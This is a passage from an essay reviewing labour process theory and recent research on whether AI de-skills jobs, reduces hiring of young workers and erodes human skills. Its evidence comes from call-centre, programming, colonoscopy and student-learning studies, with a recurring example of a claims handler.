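After 1974, sociologists and economists argued for years about Braverman's account, in what became known as the labour process debate. Many of his critics agreed that employers and workers have conflicting interests, but doubted that employers usually deal with the conflict by removing skill.

Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop, the same kind of workplace where Taylor had clashed with machinists. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* recounts that the workers there treated their quotas as a game, which they called "making out". Beating the quota earned them a bonus and their colleagues' respect, and made the day more interesting. Taylor had regarded machinists' discretion as the obstacle to a full day's work, but in Burawoy's shop it helped keep people working hard, because the game depended on it. Burawoy thought that by playing, the workers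 consented to an arrangement that mainly benefited the company. A single shop can't show how common this is, but it does show that employers have ways other than removing discretion to get effort out of the hours they pay for.

Andrew Friedman described one alternative to de-skilling, "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some leeway and hope that they will use it for the firm's benefit. Richard Edwards described another, in which large firms rely on written rules and career ladders, so that people behave well in order to be promoted. By the 1990s, Paul Thompson and others had reduced labour process theory to four core principles: employers obtain their surplus from production; competition forces them to keep changing how people work; they need some control over workers; and the two sides have opposed interests, even though employers also need workers' initiative. A tendency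 for jobs to lose skill is not among these principles. On this version of the theory, de-skilling is one strategy among several, and it should suit employers best where the work is predictable and mistakes cost the employer little.

Claims handling is only partly like that. Ruth could do everything her software requires by approving every draft within seconds. She would stay within the four-minute timer and get an excellent score, but the insurer would pay many claims for old water stains. The insurer depends on her caring whether the drafts are right, and the timer gives her a reason to stop caring.

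Marx sometimes expected industry to need broader skills. In *Marx machines and skill*, Adler quotes a passage from *Capital* where Marx writes that modern industry compels society to replace the worker who repeats one trivial operation with a "fully developed individual, fit for a variety of labours". A Marxist can therefore deny that technology always de-skills without rejecting Marx.

The critics do not refute the cost motive, since the Babbage principle saves money whether or not anyone wants control. The control motive is harder to test. Thompson observed that managers rarely give control as their reason for buying new technology, though he thought it was often an unstated one. Taylor was unusual in stating it openly. An insurer that wants to save money and one that wants to depend less on its adjusters may well buy the same drafting program. Better evidence would come from employers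 who took decisions away from workers even though it would have been cheaper not to. Researchers could look for this in studies of particular firms, but not in counts of job titles.

### Applying the theory to AI

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) is the fullest recent attempt to bring the theory to designers of workplace software. It describes machine learning as a way of "absorbing" skill, a term from the scholar James Steinhoff. Developers train a system on records of skilled work, and the employer then owns a version of the skill that remains when the workers go home. This is the paper's most convincing use of Braverman, because it fits his account of how managers collect workers' knowledge and applies to office work that managers could not have timed with a stopwatch.

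Its argument about the professions is less convincing as a case of de-skilling. The paper says that conception and execution remain separate there, with lawyers passing execution to paralegals and doctors passing it to nurses, and that AI increasingly does the execution instead. This corresponds to AI taking the six routine hours in the worked example. It threatens the paralegal's job but leaves the lawyer with the skilled part. The paper also cites Holm and Lorenz, who found that AI reduces workers' autonomy at every skill level when it gives them orders. Their finding concerns algorithmic management, and it would apply to Ruth's timer even if she wrote every decision herself.

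Burawoy's ideas are easier to apply. Gig platforms give workers quotas, badges and rankings, which the paper compares to the game in the machine shop. Drivers and couriers may feel that they are choosing to do one more job, and in a sense they are.

Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* discusses a more hopeful part of the theory, the "reunification" of labour. Braverman noted that a single machine now made pins, Adam Smith's example of divided work, turning coils of wire into millions of packaged pins a day, so nobody had to spend a lifetime sharpening points. He suggested that a group of workers could take turns designing, repairing and running such machines with no loss of output. Similarly, an AI program that explained building defects and policy law might let Ruth handle a whole claim that she now has to share with a surveyor and a lawyer.

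The theory is also limited because it assumes that somebody still has to carry out the plan. If AI both plans and carries out the work, the employer has no labour power left to control, and the worker's complaint is about losing the job.

Braverman blamed capitalism, rather than machinery, for employers' seldom reuniting work in this way. His own account of the Soviet Union makes that hard to accept as a complete explanation. Lenin urged Soviet industry to study and adopt Taylor's system, and Braverman thought that Soviet factories ended up organising work much as Western ones did. He attributed this to a poor country imitating richer ones to catch up. Even so, the Soviet case suggests that a new owner could keep Ruth's timer and drafting program unchanged, unless she and her colleagues also had a say in how the software worked.

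## Is AI reducing the skill and pay that jobs carry?

Braverman's theory implies that employers will use AI to make jobs need less skill, and then pay less for them. In at least one call centre, AI has made experience matter less. But the clearest change in American payroll data is that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs that AI can do. Base pay in those jobs has hardly moved relative to other jobs. The drop in hiring is a reason to worry about how beginners will learn, but it is weak evidence that jobs are becoming less skilled.

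### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In *Expertise*, the MIT economists Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that when a machine takes over part of a job, the effect on pay and on the number of people who do the job depends on which part it takes. People often assume that both fall. The paper's two main assumptions are that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse, and that whoever holds a job must do all of the tasks that the machine doesn't.

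Suppose a claims handler has two tasks: deciding whether a policy covers the damage, which takes years to learn, and writing to the policyholder, which most people can do.

- If AI writes the letters, handlers spend all day on decisions. Someone with poor judgement who used to make up for it with quick letters is no longer worth employing, and people with good judgement are scarce. Pay rises and there are fewer handlers.
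- If AI makes the decisions, anyone who can write a polite letter qualifies. More people can apply, so pay falls, and the insurer employs more of them.

Autor and Thompson give the example of two clerical occupations that both lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving. Only the inventory clerks' job was de-skilled, because they lost tasks such as computing prices and were left with counting and stocking.

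| Occupation (United States) | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 to 2018 | Number of workers, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

Online shopping also increased demand for inventory clerks, so lower skill requirements can't explain all of the extra jobs. But higher demand alone should have raised the clerks' pay, which instead fell.

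The same pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson counted a task as more expert if official job descriptions used rare, field-specific words to describe it. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Where the remaining work became more expert, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to other occupations. Rare words are a rough measure of skill, and the data end before generative AI, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for what AI is doing now. Autor and Thompson concede that employment in occupations like accounting clerks may also have fallen because each worker got through more work, so employers needed fewer of them.

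The model's second assumption, that the tasks in a job stay together, fails wherever an employer can divide the work as Babbage described.

De-skilling in this sense also benefits some people. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson suggest that AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay while letting nurse practitioners do more and earn more in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists. Doctors and nurses could reasonably disagree about whether to welcome this change.

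### The call-centre study

The figures on customer service agents that Crowston and Bolici read as evidence of de-skilling come from an early version of *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The final version covers 5,172 agents who answered customer chats for a large American business software company. The company gave them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, that followed each chat and suggested replies the agent could edit or ignore. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

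Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with the assistant. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, whose work also improved in quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

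One reading is that AI made the weakest workers more skilled. Agents kept some of their improvement during software outages, when the assistant could not give them suggestions. Customers were also more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit.

The other reading is that AI devalued experience. Suppose a veteran resolves three issues an hour and a novice two, so the veteran is worth up to 50% more to the employer. If the assistant raises the novice's output by 30%, to 2.6, and does nothing for the veteran, the veteran is worth only about 15% more. The veteran then has less bargaining power, despite being just as skilled. The assistant also seems to have spread the best agents' habits, since less skilled agents began to write more like the best ones. This resembles Taylor's first step, in which managers collect workers' knowledge.

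Both readings fit the results because they describe different people. The researchers did not have the data on pay and hiring needed to decide which matters more. The company could have hired more novices, paid veterans less, or shared the gains with everybody.

### Pay for programmers and translators

Pay in software development offers a test of the expertise model. Autor and Thompson reason that AI should raise senior programmers' pay because it takes over their easy tasks, such as routine debugging. They expect AI to lower entry-level pay, and perhaps to increase the number of jobs, because writing basic code is the expert part of a junior programmer's work.

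So far, young programmers' experience looks closer to the reverse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records and found that employment of young software developers had fallen substantially. For a while after ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the gap later shrank. Faster pay growth doesn't necessarily mean that the work came to require more skill. If companies mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners, average pay among the remaining young developers would rise even if nobody got a raise.

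Many translators are freelancers who charge by the word, and clients often ask them to correct a machine's translation, at a lower rate, instead of translating from scratch. Suppose a translator earns 12 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, which comes to $60. At 6 cents a word for corrections, she must correct 1,000 words an hour to earn the same. If she corrects 1,200, she earns $72 an hour, but if a bad draft slows her to 700, she earns $42.

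Neither figure shows whether the job now requires less skill. It requires as much as before if clients still need someone who can spot a mistranslated clause in a contract, even if they may pay less for it, but it requires less if they will accept anyone who writes good English. Payroll records like ADP's can't show which is true for freelancers, because freelancers aren't on the payroll.

### How beginners could lose the route to senior skill

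Many professions train beginners by giving them the easy work. Junior lawyers, for example, review contracts for years before they advise clients. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "the curriculum". The work also pays for the training. Employers have little reason to teach general skills that a worker may take to a rival, but *The AI Becker problem*, from Silicon Continent, points out that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in return for being taught.

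In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo study when this bargain survives. They find that training juniors is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

A simplified version of the argument shows where this odd number comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces X a year, juniors can leave at any time and earn whatever they can already produce, and everyone discounts the future at rate r. The firm keeps what juniors produce during training.

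1. A junior with s years of training left will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now. The firm can therefore teach the junior enough to produce at most X·e^(−rs) a year. If it teaches more, the junior walks out.
2. If training lasts T years, the junior's output at every moment, discounted back to the start, is worth X·e^(−rT) a year. The total is T·X·e^(−rT).
3. That total is largest when T = 1/r. The junior then starts at X/e, so a graduate produces *e* times as much as a beginner.

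At a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years. A lawyer who will eventually produce $300,000 a year starts at about $110,000, and the firm collects a present value of about $552,000 before the costs of hiring and teaching. If AI can cheaply match a junior who produces $200,000, the firm must bring juniors up to that level at once, which leaves less to teach in exchange for their work. Training shrinks to about two years and the firm collects about $405,000. But if AI also doubles a trained lawyer's output to $600,000, three times what AI can match, training lasts five years again and the firm collects about $1.1 million. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo describing these opposing effects as "a race between the two".

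Beginners can also learn less without losing their jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who pick up the skill of whichever expert they work beside. Suppose the best adjuster in the country trains four juniors, and then automation means she needs only two. The other two go to a mediocre adjuster who couldn't attract them before. All four have jobs, but a generation later only two people know what the best adjuster knew. The displaced juniors can't pay to stay with her, because they have no savings, their wages can't go below zero, and they can't borrow against their future skill. The effect reverses if automation saves the best adjuster enough time to supervise more juniors than before.

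In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, if people learn enough on the job, the same technology at the same price can lead to two different economies. In one, managers use AI to create new work for beginners, who learn from it and become better managers. In the other, firms automate so much entry-level work that learning dwindles, and cheaper AI can then push the economy into a "human-capital trap". Firms earn about the same profit either way, so the loss falls almost entirely on workers. Beginners' wages are higher in the low-learning economy, so decent starting pay would not show that beginners are learning. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones, because a general tax on AI would discourage both automation and the creation of new tasks.

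These models describe how the route to senior skill could close, but they are not evidence that it has. Autor and Thompson are less worried, because they expect new institutions to provide any training that junior jobs no longer do, as medical residencies and flight simulators already let beginners practise under supervision. That seems plausible where somebody will pay for it. Trainee pilots have simulators partly because practising in a real plane risks a crash, but an insurer has no such obvious reason to build one for Tom, the beginner in Ruth's office.

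### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that employers are closing the route comes from the ADP records, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment for this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job loss across the whole economy.

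The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mainly to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, young workers' employment shows no similar decline.

It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to decline before ChatGPT, although they went on to fall well below their pre-pandemic position. They also employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect along with other causes, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

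The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The survey figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results from the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, so the finding is more reliable for those industries than for the economy as a whole.

Results from other countries vary. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United Kingdom. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little effect on earnings or working hours in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Average pay and hours can hold steady while employers hire fewer people, so the Danish result conflicts less with the American data on beginners than with predictions of general upheaval.

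### De-skilling or weak demand?

A fall in hiring could mean that employers want less of the work, whoever does it. Under Autor and Thompson's model, looking at pay and employment together could distinguish this from a change in skill.

| What has changed | Pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Employers want less of the work | Falls | Falls |
| The job needs less expertise | Falls | Rises |
| The job needs more expertise | Rises | Falls |

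Young workers in exposed occupations don't fit the de-skilling row. Their employment fell, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, including starting pay for young recruits. Weak demand for beginners seems the most likely explanation, since employers are often slow to cut wages. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. An employer that needs both less expertise and less work would cut pay, but the number of jobs could rise or fall because the two changes could offset each other.

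Researchers could get more direct evidence by following the same job in firms with steady business, before and after they adopt AI. They could check how long a recruit takes to reach the required standard, what experience employers ask for, and how much more they pay a veteran than a novice. If an insurer with a growing number of claims starts hiring adjusters with two weeks' training at lower pay, it has de-skilled the job. A hiring freeze because fewer people are buying home insurance would not be de-skilling, even if the insurer blamed AI.

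Pay and employment figures would miss a case like Ruth's, where the job needs less skill but nobody has lost work or pay.

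## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they work with AI?

Beginners tend to learn less when they let AI do the thinking, but can learn more when they ask it to explain things. There is less evidence on people who are already trained. The best-known study found that experienced doctors detected less when working without AI after their clinics had introduced it, but two other studies of the same procedure found no decline.

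### Doing well with AI and learning from it

Ruth's decision letters can improve after she gets the drafting program without her getting better at writing them. Psychologists use "performance" for how well someone does a task during practice, and "learning" for a change that lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI and points out that AI companies' usage records cover performance but not learning.

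People can perform better with AI but learn less. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. Those who practised maths with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

Practice builds skill partly because it is hard. People who have to recall a rule, notice a mistake and work out how to fix it often remember more later than people whose practice went smoothly, a pattern known as "desirable difficulties". Ruth used to get some practice at comparing whenever she checked a water stain against the policyholder's story to reach a decision. She misses that practice when a draft gives her the decision with the comparison already done.

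But difficulty helps only if the learner can respond to it. In another trial that Fan describes, with 329 students, AI feedback that prompted students to reflect on their work led to far fewer revisions than feedback that told them what to change. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the prompts.

### Doctors who look for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

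*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the tool arrived and three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

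Scientific American wrote that performance dropped "whenever the system was unavailable", which makes AI sound like the established cause. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of the many other things that changed at the same time.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test this. The mix of patients may also have changed. The fall remained after the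 researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by an ordinary one. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. De-skilling could also produce this pattern, because the best detectors would have the most skill to lose.

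The results with AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% without it before. If their only problem were dependence on the tool, they should have done better than 28.4% when they had it. Either AI made them worse even while it was helping them, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI. The second seems more likely to me, but the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

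Whatever the cause, the doctors did not find fewer of the most worrying growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancers in six patients before and eight after.

### Studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning, and the only direct evidence of skill loss it found was the Polish study. The review had a single author, was not meant to be exhaustive, and missed two colonoscopy studies that point the other way.

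*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups of researchers.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
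|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones for polyps of at least 5 mm, so only the changes along each row can be compared. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no loss and no lasting gain in either Norwegian group.

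The Norwegian study can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had been in the study an average of 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in spotting them.

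Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm might exist only while doctors are used to having the tool. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), makes this less convincing. It covers a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors there also worked both with and without AI, yet their detection without it did not decline over the three years. However, this was only one centre, and three more years of experience could again have offset a loss.

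Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look unlikely, though a temporary loss of attention is still possible. Endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are very unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, but they might search less carefully once they are used to a machine pointing adenomas out. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whatever the cause, but a hospital could probably restore attention faster than it could retrain a doctor.

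### Losses that nobody measures

A gradual loss of skill would be harder to notice than a sudden one. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 people at a North American hospital system where an AI tool had begun drafting radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The group included doctors, physicists, administrators and the specialists who draw up the plans. By the hospital's usual measures, planning became 15% faster and the plans improved. But after a few months, staff began to say things like "My intuition is rusting" and "I approve too quickly".

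Ehsan and colleagues use the term "intuition rust" for a gradual dulling of judgement that performance figures don't show. They argue that it grew into lasting harm, as manual skills atrophied and people became less sure of their professional identity.

The study is good evidence that these specialists felt they were getting worse, but the researchers relied on interviews, workshops and observation and did not test anyone's skill. Someone who approves plans too quickly may still be able to draw up an excellent one. During the year, the researchers also added a display showing staff which colleagues had changed a plan and why, so staff were later using a modified tool. To find out whether skills are declining, the hospital could ask its planners to draft a few old cases unaided every six months and have colleagues grade the plans without knowing who drew them up or when. Ruth's insurer could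 do the same with claims, since at present it would discover that she had become worse at judging water stains only after wrongly paying for a kitchen.

### Why some learners lose and others gain

Economists' models of lost apprenticeship assume that beginners like Tom, Ruth's new colleague, learn by doing the work. In most experiments on this, some people practise with AI and others without it, and then everybody takes a test unaided.

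Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI. According to Fan, the developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The experiment was small and short, but professionals often have to learn new tools this way.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 participants. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, against 11%.

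Much of that gap may not be real. The researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left the control group with fewer weak participants. Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second experiment, in which they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), which is a better estimate than the original 17, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

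Participants were also paid the same however many questions they got right, so skipping questions didn't reduce their pay. Adults who could already do fractions had probably not forgotten how after a quarter of an hour. More likely, some of them didn't feel like going back to arithmetic once they had seen a machine do it. That matters for learning too, since people who give up don't practise, but it isn't the same as losing a skill.

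Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.28 of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above about 61% of the control group. A week later it was 3.9 points, or 0.21 of a standard deviation. Both groups studied for the same length of time, but the students with AI spent slightly less of it writing and slightly more reading and searching.

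The most likely explanation for the difference is what people asked the AI to do. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people who had AI said they mainly used it to get answers.

| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved later without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, with no AI | – | 77% |

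By contrast, 61% of Contractor and Reyes' AI users worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% had it do the work for them. The students who had it do the work handed in better essays at first, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without AI. The students also had more reason to want to understand, because they knew a test was coming and that their pay depended on how well they did.

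Neither trial randomised how people used the AI, however. In the table, people who ignored the chatbot did much better than people who never had one. Ignoring it can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored about the same on the easy screening test. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen from the start. The 9% in Contractor and Reyes' study is roughly seven students.

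Better evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned the kind of help people received. Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a version of GPT-4 that offered hints instead of solutions. This group did 127% better than the control group during practice and not detectably worse on the exam. The researchers decided who got which version, so keener students could not have chosen the hints. Fan also reports a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by almost a standard deviation. Ruth's insurer could use this kind of coaching to train people for difficult phone calls, with the trainees still doing the talking.

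*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied the price of help. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order, and some could pay a few cents to have the computer place one object. People with the cheapest help improved least (by 1.32 correct placements a minute) and people with no help improved most (by 1.95), but differences of that size could easily be chance. People who spent more of their time reasoning alone before asking for help gained more skill, while the number of times they asked made no clear difference. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it fits the idea that a beginner can ask for help often and still learn, provided that they try first.

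Fan seems right to conclude that who does the thinking is a strong and consistent candidate explanation, but not yet an established one. An experimenter can assign a tool that gives hints, but can't make people think about the hints.

### Do the experiments apply at work?

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, and many of the participants were students. A few studies come closer to working life.

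*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month trial in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. When the lawyers later did a task without it, the senior ones outperformed the control group. The junior ones did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which an employer who looked only at the average would miss. Apparently, some juniors learned from the drafts and others relied on them instead of learning.

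Yao's own study followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. The study had no direct record of who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, people who showed stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Those who had also reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear disadvantage. The signs are ambiguous, because programmers who become good without AI also solve more problems at the first attempt. But the pattern is what you would expect if people who know they will have to work without AI use it in ways that leave them able to do so.

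People may still learn physical skills well with AI, because they have to move their own hands. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a control group even in sessions without the guidance.

Beginners also learn from colleagues, which short experiments don't capture. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was shallower than reading, searching and trial and error. In 12 of 13 interviews, they no longer took basic questions about code to senior colleagues because AI answered them, though they still asked about business rules and system design. Seniors may welcome having fewer questions to answer, but they also have fewer chances to notice what a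 beginner has misunderstood, so a mistaken belief could go uncorrected for months.

### Is it a loss if the machine does the job better?

Hardly anyone minds that accountants no longer add up long columns in their heads. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) say that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems, and they expect AI to free doctors to oversee the machines, perform complex procedures and talk to patients. They worry, though, that trainees who rely on AI too early will never learn the basics. For trained doctors, they think de-skilling becomes a legitimate concern only when AI can do a whole task by itself.

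That seems to be the wrong way round, because losing a skill matters most while the job still needs it.

But the reply is stronger than its critics tend to admit, even where AI does cause skill loss. Suppose AI caused the whole fall in Poland, so that the share of examinations in which doctors find adenomas drops from 28.4% to 22.4% whenever the tool is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points.

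- If AI lifts detection from the original 28.4% to 36.5%, patients gain 8.1 points when it is on and lose 6.0 when it is off. Overall detection rises as long as AI is on for more than 43% of examinations (6.0 ÷ 14.1).
- Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials flattered AI by comparing it with doctors it had already weakened. In that case it lifts detection from 22.4% to 30.5%, a gain of only 2.1 points on the original rate, and it has to be on for more than 74% of examinations (6.0 ÷ 8.1).

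These sums give a tiny adenoma the same weight as a dangerous one, and the Polish centres did worse than either, at 25.3% with AI. But patients can still benefit overall from a tool that makes their doctors worse at working without it.

When AI is unavailable, the consequences depend on whether the work can wait. If it breaks down before a routine colonoscopy, the clinic can usually book another day. Doctors who advise ambulance crews from a distance can't do that. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* surveyed such doctors, and some feared that constant reliance on AI would leave them helpless if the system failed. This was a prediction, but the fear is reasonable for any job where failures are rare and urgent. Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the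 tool arrived, and their detection fell anyway.

The most common reason given for keeping a skill is that people need it to check the AI's output, but the evidence that it helps them do so is mixed. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Expertise helped readers catch errors, but even the most experienced missed more than half. In another study, wrong advice misled 44 doctors even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on AI.

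Some failures can't be detected by any one person, however skilled. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before researchers tested it independently and found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors saw one patient at a time, so they couldn't have calculated that rate. Hospitals need audits to catch this sort of failure, even if nobody has lost any skill.

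Human checking can also make things worse. In a trial that Sánchez cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models are much better. Where AI is that far ahead, a human check is useful only if the human can tell which answers are wrong. Ruth probably can with a water stain, because she can phone the policyholder and learn things the AI doesn't know. She may be able to add little to a calculation of rebuilding costs. The skills most worth keeping for checking AI are therefore the ones that draw on information it doesn't have. Sánchez also suggests that doctors form their own view before they consult the AI. This would at least keep them practising, though nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves their skill.

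The reply is about how well the work gets done, not who gains from it, so it leaves out bargaining power. Keeping the skill may not add much to a worker's bargaining power, because practice can't reverse de-skilling of the job. Ruth's skill still gives her some leverage if the insurer needs her when the software fails, or if a rival without the software would hire her. She loses that leverage if she loses the skill. Some workers are also passing their knowledge on to AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found them writing down their unspoken know-how as instructions and standards for AI to follow. Doing so makes the tools more useful to the developers, but it also carries out Taylor's first step for the company.

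Losing a skill can also mean losing pride in the work. The cancer specialists in Ehsan and colleagues' study feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice". Better treatment plans don't resolve that complaint, because people can value being able to do something well even when a machine does it better, as chess players do. People can also take pride in new abilities, and over a third of the answers in Choudhuri's survey described work that had previously been out of the developer's reach. But a specialist who spent twenty years learning to plan treatments may not feel that supervising software makes up for no longer planning them.

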